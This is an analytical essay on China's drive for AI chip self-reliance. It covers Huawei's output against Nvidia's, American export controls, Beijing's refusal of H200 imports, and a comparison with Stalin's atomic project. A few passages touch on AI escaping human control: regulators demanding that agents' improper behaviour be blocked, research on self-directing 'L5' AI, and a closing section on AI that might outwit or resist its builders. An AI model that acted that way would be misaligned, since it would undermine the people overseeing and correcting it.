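CANN may improve faster than the hardware. Chinese developers cannot get enough Nvidia chips, so they have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults, and Huawei has published many of the software's components so that they can.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable system, and a successor due in late 2026 is to link 8,192. Epoch AI thinks this is where Huawei competes best, but data has to take slower and more crowded routes between distant chips, and Huawei hasn't published enough measurements to show how much this reduces performance. The 384-chip system also uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one, according to Tom's Hardware, though this matters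 less in China than it would in the United States because China has plentiful electricity.

### Targets, funds and quotas

Made in China 2025, an industrial program Beijing launched in 2015, aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025. They supplied about 30 percent, according to CSIS. Chinese companies did supply 35 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment, exceeding the 30 percent target.

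The state has paid for much of this through three national chip funds, known together as the Big Fund. MERICS puts their total at more than 686 billion yuan, or €87.5 billion:

| Fund | Year | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 140 billion yuan |
| Second | 2019 | 200 billion yuan |
| Third | 2024 | 345 billion yuan |

(The two later sums in MERICS's timeline are ten times too large in yuan, but the euro figures are on the right scale.) Local governments and private investors also fund the effort. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in total public funding, nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised. Still, the three national funds together come to about a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2026.

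Beijing also creates demand for Chinese chipmaking tools. According to The Decoder's summary of a Reuters report, officials approving new or expanded chip plants now require at least half of the equipment to be Chinese. The rule has not been published. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions for advanced production lines where no Chinese machine exists. The quota therefore has the most effect on plants making older kinds of chip, in which China is already strong.

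The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Market share is a poor measure of technical progress, though, because it also rises when foreign chips stop arriving. For example, Nvidia stopped shipping its H200 to China in November 2026 (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

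Developers can combine many weaker chips, so it makes sense to multiply the number of chips by the performance of each, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recommends in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 and counts an H100 as 1.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
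| Average performance per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average between six and seven times as powerful, so Huawei's total computing power is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

The number of Huawei chips is uncertain because it depends on secret stocks and smuggled memory. Epoch AI, which calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, assumes 750,000 chips with the slower memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign memory, and 320,000 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled memory. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* earlier estimated 4 percent for 2026, on assumptions generous to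 Huawei.

These are theoretical speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider. But the comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power China produces, so adding the rest would bring China's total to about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. The comparison also leaves out Nvidia's American competitors, including Google and AMD.

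Without foreign high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Importing AI chips could change China's position just as much. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of almost 880,000 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips would have matched Huawei's entire production for the year if they had all been delivered.

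### Forecasts

Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months while admitting that it could not meet demand. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that hopes to make the country over 70 percent self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

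| Who | Target or forecast |
|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | Over 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028 |
| Beijing, as reported by Reuters | Mass production with Chinese EUV machines by 2028 |
| Zhejiang Province | Chips and equipment for nodes from 7 to 3 nm within five years of January 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei's output down to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027 |
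| Tim Rühlig, EU Institute for Security Studies, in DW | "A decade or so" for China to catch up |
| Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary, November 2026 | China "probably many years behind" |

Bessent's remark fits the independent estimates but adds little to them. He was also defending a policy, arguing that month that the United States needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips.

The Chinese targets conflict with the outside forecasts less than they seem to. Ren's goal is about how much of the supply chain is Chinese, while Epoch AI and Rühlig forecast when China will match the best foreign technology. China could become 70 percent self-sufficient and still be years behind that technology.

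The main disagreement is over when China's EUV machines will be ready. Epoch AI assumes it will be after 2030, while Beijing's target is 2028. If Beijing met that target, SMIC could print finer patterns with fewer exposures, and the forecasts for the 2030s would have to change. Huawei would still need enough memory to go with the better dies. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's capacity for high-bandwidth memory were 18 times as large in 2030 as at the end of 2026, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

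## How has Beijing answered American export controls?

Chinese AI companies need more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can supply, and since 2022 they have tried nearly every way to get it from American chips. But when Washington offered in 2025 and 2026 to let China buy some of the chips it had restricted, Chinese officials discouraged or blocked most of the purchases.

### The controls from 2019 to 2026

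| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Requires a licence to supply Huawei |
| 2020 | Extends this to chips made abroad with American technology, which ends Huawei's supply from TSMC |
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits on chips and equipment |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more firms and other organisations |
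| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market |
| July and August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 after all, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agrees to consider licences for the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these export controls, has said the 2022 and 2023 measures were meant to limit both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them.

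Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just outside the limits. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia slowed the communication on two of its best products and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the communication test, so both chips needed a licence. Nvidia's next Chinese model, the H20, had far less calculating power but fast memory.

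Chinese companies could not get round the rules by buying through foreign subsidiaries either. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In December 2024 the agency turned to parts and tools, with new limits on high-bandwidth memory and a blacklist aimed at the production of advanced chips (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

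### The November 2026 rule on renting

None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting time on restricted chips that someone else owned abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap.

Two press reports contradict the text of the rule on important points. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, but Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it took effect immediately on 16 November. It covers data centres "wherever located", but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as covering those in countries under American arms embargoes. The embargo list identifies the restricted customers, which are companies with headquarters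 or an ultimate parent in one of those countries, including China, or in Macau.

The restriction applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's rating is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A data centre would therefore need a licence to use more than about 760 H200s to serve Chinese customers. Owners cannot avoid the requirement by dividing the chips among several sites that work as one.

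Officials will judge licence applications case by case. The agency exempted the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries can qualify for an exemption.

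### Stockpiling, smuggling and renting

Washington tightened its controls in stages, and Chinese firms stockpiled between rounds. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, which were still legal to sell to China. Chinese companies also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. These supplies kept Chinese laboratories and Huawei's production lines running for a few years, but supplies run out, and stored chips become less useful as newer ones appear.

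Smuggling is harder to measure. The most prominent recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Newsday reports that Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on to another country, and that Malaysia opened its own inquiry. According to press reports that Johnson cites, Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed came to $12 billion, but nobody has established publicly how many of those chips reached China. The case also shows why officials worry about renting, since a company with a legitimate reason to hold thousands of chips for Chinese customers can easily use that business as cover for shipping some of them.

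Renting let Chinese developers use newer chips than they could legally import, without smuggling them. For Beijing, the weakness is that foreigners can end the arrangement. Nvidia was already doing so before the November rule, reportedly by telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

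### Efficient training and distillation

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, which the company trained on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each word or piece of a word, which saves most of the calculation. DeepSeek also used eight-bit numbers for much of the work, where most developers used sixteen-bit numbers. Because Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s to satisfy the American rules, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data while they were calculating.

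DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The low cost led some commentators to say the controls had failed. But DeepSeek had used a type of American chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year. It also published its methods, so American laboratories with many more chips could use them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

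Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer still needs chips for the training but can skip much of the research that produced the stronger model. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

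Export controls on chips do not stop distillation, because the American company runs the model itself and sends out text. Distillation can help Chinese developers catch up, but it is a poor way to take the lead because the stronger model has to exist first. Like renting, it also leaves them dependent on access to American products.

### Chinese chips and retaliation with minerals

Of Beijing's responses, only replacing American chips with Chinese ones could end China's dependence, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

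Beijing's retaliation works by making the controls more damaging to the United States. China dominates the mining or refining of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, and on 3 December 2024, one day after the American rules on memory chips, it banned sales of both to the United States. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths, used in powerful magnets, mainly in response to American tariffs.

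The strongest evidence that retaliation works comes from the autumn of 2025. In late September the Commerce Department extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. On 9 October Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths, including reviews of exports used to make advanced chips. Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and both governments suspended their measures for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

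China had obtained the suspension of one rule, while the restrictions of 2022, 2023 and 2024 stayed in place. But the threat of further trouble may also have discouraged new controls. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Newsday. The remark is weak evidence, because Trump did not mention minerals and was explaining away a quarrel within his own cabinet.

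### The chips that Beijing would not buy

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in China in a single quarter in early 2025, before Washington imposed the licence requirement in April. When the Trump administration changed its mind in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese leaders reportedly took this as an insult.

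On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track them or switch them off. In August Chinese officials reportedly pressed companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September they told the largest technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia product made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

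Trump then made a better offer. In December he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has between six and seven times the H20's processing performance on the American government's own measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January:

- Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
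- A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they left for China.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen the people who used the chips remotely, and the exporter had to list remote users in China and several other countries.
- The exporter had to certify that American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders.

Washington also imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

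By May, ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but they also needed Beijing's. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had to approve each purchase. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

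Beijing eased its limits on H200 imports slightly in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Officials directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

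On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, she put licensed sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number Washington had approved by May.

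Three days later Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" and attributed it to their efforts to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies did want the H200, but their government held back the approvals, so the lack of orders was not a sign of weak demand. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of Chinese intentions than Bessent's remark or Nvidia's halt. Kress gave no reason for the halt, which came the day after Washington announced the rule on renting.

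### Why Beijing refused

Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 mainly to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. A developer who can buy an H200 has little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. China's planning agency let a few leading companies buy enough chips to ease their shortage and kept the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. This has left other companies short of chips, because Huawei cannot meet the demand.

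Security fears probably played a part. The Cyberspace Administration published no proof of a backdoor, but American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location, and the H200s had to pass through an American laboratory before reaching China. Washington could also have learned something about who was using the chips from the list of remote users. But a government convinced that the chips were compromised would be unlikely to have let ByteDance and Tencent install 20,000 of them.

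Bargaining is the hardest motive to test. Washington offered the H200 within months of Beijing's cool response to the H20, so Chinese officials had reason to think that refusing chips would bring better offers. They may have been holding out for newer Nvidia chips, or for relief from the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which Chinese industry needs more. But they refused most of the improved offer too, and they have not said publicly what they would accept. The bargaining explanation would be much stronger if Washington made a still better offer and Beijing then bought freely.

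Caution also made commercial sense. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. A company takes a large risk if it plans its data centres around a supplier whose government may change its mind within three months, and Nvidia's sudden halt in November 2026 must have made that risk seem greater.

The H200 episode is probably the closest recent parallel to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. In both 1946 and 2026, the United States offered something valuable on terms that would have preserved its lead, and its rival preferred a slower route under its own control. Lutnick openly said that the terms would preserve the American lead, which Baruch never did. Stalin also seems to have doubted that the Americans would keep their side of the bargain.

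The two offers were very different, however. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up the bomb, and Stalin refused so that he could build one. Nobody asked China to give up AI, or even to slow down, in return for the H200. By refusing the chip, Beijing denied its AI developers computing power they could have used at once, and delayed them for the sake of its chipmakers. The refusal is good evidence that China's leaders will sacrifice a great deal for self-reliance, but it is little guide to how they would respond to a proposal on accidents or misuse, because accepting one would not make China depend on an American supplier.

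### Did the controls create the drive for self-reliance?

China's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls in the table. The first national chip fund and Made in China 2025 both came before them, and in April 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger. China has also built dominant solar panel and battery industries without a comparable foreign ban forcing it to, so its planners do not need American pressure to want a domestic industry.

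But even the early policies were partly a reaction to Washington. In 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Chinese engineers designed their own processor instead and finished the upgrade a few years later than planned. In April 2018 an American ban on sales to the phone and network company ZTE stopped most of its business until Trump lifted the ban that July. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei therefore confirmed a fear Chinese leaders already had.

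American export controls changed the behaviour of Chinese companies. Before 2019 the state wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but Huawei and the internet firms cared mostly about quality and bought theirs abroad. Chinese chip factories likewise preferred foreign machines. The controls gave all of them a commercial reason to do what officials had urged for years. The CSIS study of China's localization drive finds that allied export controls gave it added impetus, and Jin and colleagues connect American containment with the growth of open Chinese models.

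Some people who know the controls well have gone further. Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred on Chinese competitors. He had a great deal to gain from selling in China, but he was not the only critic. Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for the rules of 2022 to 2024 as commerce secretary, said near the end of her term that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". She thought American investment in chips mattered more.

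The main evidence that controls slowed China down is a comparison of what its companies could do before and after. In 2020 Huawei sold a phone with a 5 nm chip made by TSMC. Six years later, SMIC's densest process in mass production still fits fewer transistors into the same area than that TSMC process did, largely because SMIC lacks EUV machines. Liang's complaint about chips also supports the case, and he has no interest in flattering American policy.

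These findings are compatible because China's resolve is distinct from its results. Controls on finished chips hurt Chinese AI developers now but help Chinese chip designers in the long run by giving them a protected market. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold back both groups. A study that combined the two types of control could find almost any effect.

When Washington relaxed some of its export controls in 2025 and 2026, Beijing blocked the newly allowed imports itself. This is a rough test of what would happen without the controls. If they were the main thing sustaining the drive for self-reliance, the drive should have weakened when Washington relaxed them. The test is imperfect because other controls remained, and after years of restrictions Chinese leaders had good reason to expect the lifted ones to return. It suggests that the controls sped up a policy Beijing already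 had, and that lifting them now would not make China a willing customer again.

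## How closely does China's drive resemble Stalin's?

China's drive most resembles Stalin's in its leaders' distrust of a stronger rival, and differs most in the technology and in who builds it.

| Feature | Stalin's bomb | China's AI | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's backing | A decree and a powerful deputy | Speeches, plans and a Politburo session | Partial |
| Fear of coercion | The American atomic monopoly | Loss of chips, American hacking models | Close |
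| Distrust of offers | Stalin refuses the Baruch Plan | Beijing blocks most H200 chips | Close |
| Price of independence | Forced labour in a ruined country | Subsidies and delay | Partial |
| Rival's knowledge | Espionage | Distillation, recruitment, published research | Partial |
| Finish | A successful test | None in sight | Slight |
| Builders | One state organisation | Competing companies | Slight |
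| Civilian use | Almost none | Very wide | Slight |
| Openness | Secret towns and factories | Many published models | Slight |
| Foreign inputs | Mostly from occupied or allied lands | Chips and machines from rivals | Slight |

### What the two efforts share

Xi has become more visibly attached to AI. He sent a letter to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2018, and in July 2026 he went there to give the main speech. According to the state broadcaster's article *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (CCTV.com, 2026), he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. But he spreads his support more widely than Stalin did. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that China's leaders care about AI far more than about any other technology, but that Xi values it for what it does for a huge number of industries.

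Xi can commit the state on his own, as Stalin could, so a foreign government knows whom it has to convince. Xi has also publicly called for AI to stay under human control, so he could accept a safety measure without contradicting himself. But his public position is less reassuring than it seems, because Stalin also publicly endorsed strict international control while he built his bomb.

Stalin feared that Washington could use an atomic monopoly to pressure the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders have already faced such pressure from the bans on sales to ZTE and Huawei, and they have recently voiced a fear closer to Stalin's. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. A government with this fear will resist any agreement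 that preserves its rival's lead, but it might welcome a rule against attacking power grids. As security minister, Chen has an interest in stressing foreign threats, so his article may overstate how worried the rest of the leadership is.

China's drive most closely resembles Stalin's in its distrust of American offers. Besides blocking most of the H200 chips, Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A Chinese state newspaper called the idea a Cold War tactic, and Moscow had suspected Baruch's plan of a similar purpose. But the calls of September 2026 came from American companies, above all from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump dismissed their warnings. Because Washington had not offered a slowdown, Beijing's refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond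 to one that bound both countries.

Independence required heavy sacrifices in both countries. Stalin relied largely on forced labour, while China, which is far richer, has relied mostly on subsidies and on making its AI developers wait for Huawei chips. The waiting is more informative than the subsidies, because it shows that Beijing accepts slower progress in AI in return for its own chips, whereas Stalin used forced labour to get a bomb sooner. An agreement that relied on foreign control of those chips would therefore be very hard to reach, but Beijing has shown that it will put some things ahead of speed.

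Both countries also learned from their rivals. Soviet spies supplied the American bomb design, and Chinese developers have used distillation and hired former ASML engineers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from the Soviet case that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind the leader, leaving it little time for safety research. If Ord is right, the United States cannot count on a long lead and has reason to want Chinese laboratories to be careful too.

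The laboratories may see less reason to bargain if they expect to get safety methods without making concessions. Martin Chorzempa says in Thompson's article that they regard themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on security and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend).

### A technology without a finish

In March 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven differences that weaken the analogy between AI and nuclear technology:

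- the leading role of private companies
- less secrecy
- greater economic impact and wider spread
- dangers that are harder to see
- systems that are harder to make safe
- developments that are harder to verify
- strategic value with no obvious limit

They also named four differences between the late 1940s and the present. Most of the list still holds, but later events have made parts of it outdated.

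The point about strategic value has held up. A successful test gave the Soviet Union the bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that further nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They saw no similar leveling-off for AI. This makes limits harder to agree on, because neither China nor the United States ever has enough. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

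An agreement on AI would also have to define the capability it limits, and outsiders might not notice when a laboratory achieved that capability. Radioactive debris revealed the Soviet test, but the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects superintelligence to leave no comparable sign.

One could also conclude the opposite, because if there is no finish, there may be no single day on which one side loses everything. Sheehan reports that Bessent, the American treasury secretary, believes a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient, but adds that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. The Modern War Institute also cites Jeffrey Ding, who has found that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread. If these doubts are justified, a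 lead of a few months matters much less than having the only bomb did, and both countries can risk some restraint. Beijing's willingness to wait for its own chips fits this view better than Bessent's.

### Companies, customers and published models

Stalin could have stopped the Soviet project with one order to Beria's committee, whereas Xi would have to restrain Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and many others. These companies compete under what Yu (2026) calls "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI*. More companies mean more chances for someone to break an agreement, perhaps without the government's knowledge.

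Zaidi and Dafoe expected private companies to push AI forward whatever governments did. This part of the list is less accurate now. Washington decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Beijing decides which ones Chinese companies may buy. Zhou (周, 2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Bessent has pressed leading American AI companies to discuss putting about 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle of the government's choosing. In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by those agents. Both governments could impose an agreement on their companies more easily than in 2021, but they also want those companies to win, so they may be reluctant to enforce it.

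Stalin could have given up the bomb without taking away anything ordinary Soviet citizens used, whereas AI is already a large business in China. CCTV.com puts the core industries of the country's "intelligent economy" at more than a trillion yuan. This rules out a proposal like Baruch's, under which an international authority would take over the technology. Commercial interest probably makes narrower agreements easier, since a company loses customers if its products misbehave. But customers also reward whoever releases a better model first, so a cautious company can lose business too.

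In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. That is still true of using a model, but training a leading one now takes a data centre that may cost billions of dollars. A rule about training would therefore have to cover only a few organisations, rather than the millions of people who use models.

The contrast between atomic secrecy and open AI now applies better to Chinese companies than to the leading American ones. The Soviet Union hid its weapons laboratory, whereas Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the weights of Kimi K3, V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Zhou says these models cost a fraction as much as comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth. Several leading American developers keep their weights private, although Meta published those of Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

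Published weights let foreigners examine a Chinese model without sending inspectors to China. The Soviet project never allowed such scrutiny. But once thousands of people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them, a problem the bomb did not pose. A rule on dangerous models would therefore have to work before release. Beijing would probably resist broad limits on publishing. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that it uses cheap, open models to win users abroad. Chinese companies that publish models today may also keep their most important ones secret, such as a system with great military value.

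### Foreign suppliers and outside checks

Stalin found most of his early uranium in Eastern Europe, beyond American reach. Chinese developers still do much of their training on Nvidia chips, and China's chip factories still need foreign machines. Zaidi and Dafoe thought governments could control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry than the AI supply chain. Washington has since shown it can restrict chips too, but the smuggling and Chinese bans on mineral exports that followed suggest Zaidi and Dafoe were right about the disruption.

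Chips may also make an AI agreement easier to verify. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, argues that governments could make verification no harder than what they have already managed with nuclear weapons if they focused on hardware and prepared the technical methods early. As long as China buys its best chips abroad, the sellers know roughly how many it has received legally.

China's dependence on foreign suppliers also makes Beijing less willing to agree to a count of its chips. Whenever Washington uses that dependence as leverage, Chinese leaders have another reason to end it. If they succeed, outsiders will learn little about China's computing power from foreign sales records and will need access to Chinese chip plants, the kind of access Stalin refused. The best time to agree on counting chips may therefore be before China becomes self-reliant, but that is also when Beijing has the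 most reason to see the count as an American tool.

### The 1940s and the 2020s

Zaidi and Dafoe identify four ways in which the setting of the atomic talks differed from today's. The talks followed a catastrophic war, and the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The negotiating powers had just been allies, but their political and economic systems were incompatible, which made their relationship more zero-sum than the one between today's great powers. They also knew less about each other than today's powers do.

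Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement about relations, made before the American chip controls of 2022 and the Chinese mineral bans, now looks too hopeful. The November article in the party journal *Qiushi*, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026), blames repeated export controls for a loss of trust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It refers only to "certain countries" and does not mention China's own restrictions.

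Americans can read China's plans and download its models, so they can learn more about it than they could about Stalin's Soviet Union. But Thompson writes that people in the AI industry often tell him they are not experts on China, then justify American strategy by what they think China will do. In the same article, Qian warns that each country imagines advanced AI in terms of its own strengths, and so may not recognise what the other is building.

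### Security of supply or a race to superhuman AI

A country that wants security of supply succeeds once no foreign government can cut off its supplies, even if foreign products are still better, and more than one country can achieve this. A country racing to build superhuman AI has to get there first, at least if it believes that the winner will dominate everyone else.

Stalin's aim was closer to the first. The Americans already had the bomb, and he wanted his own so that they could not intimidate him. The Soviet precedent is therefore a good reason to expect that nobody will talk Beijing out of making its own chips. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would risk everything to reach superhuman AI before the United States.

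Beijing's limits on chip imports and its targets for adoption both fit the aim of secure supply. Osaji thinks Chinese leaders have understood that a country could dominate AI without owning the strongest model. The evidence of a race comes mainly from companies and researchers. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investors' meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, is devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic in this area. Chorzempa believes that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people suppose, though he calls himself an outlier.

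If China's main aim is secure supply, agreement on accidents and testing is easier, because it would not make China depend on anyone. Agreement is harder if the terms let the United States monitor or control the chips, for instance by requiring exported chips to report their location. In a race, even modest precautions would be difficult, because testing would slow development.

The two aims could still produce the same behaviour for years. A country planning to win a long race would first secure a supply of chips that nobody could cut off, even if that delayed it. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is consistent with such a plan. The state also does not have to enter the race itself if it lets ambitious companies compete.

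This objection is serious, but such a plan would give American laboratories a head start of several years in a contest that whoever reaches superhuman AI first is supposed to win outright. The plan makes sense only if Beijing thinks that superhuman AI is far off or that coming second would be bearable. A government that thinks either has less to lose by agreeing to precautions. Beijing's view could change quickly, though. Stalin ran a small bomb project until Hiroshima, then started a crash program two weeks later, and a spectacular American success with AI might have a similar effect on Xi.

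### A danger to its own maker

An atomic bomb could go off by accident, but it had no aims and could not resist its builders. The Modern War Institute notes that even the doomsday machine feared in the Cold War was a rudimentary object, and that nuclear security meant controlling people. AI security also means controlling a system that might outwit them. Zaidi and Dafoe already thought AI accidents would be harder to manage than accidents with bombs or power plants, because AI systems adapt.

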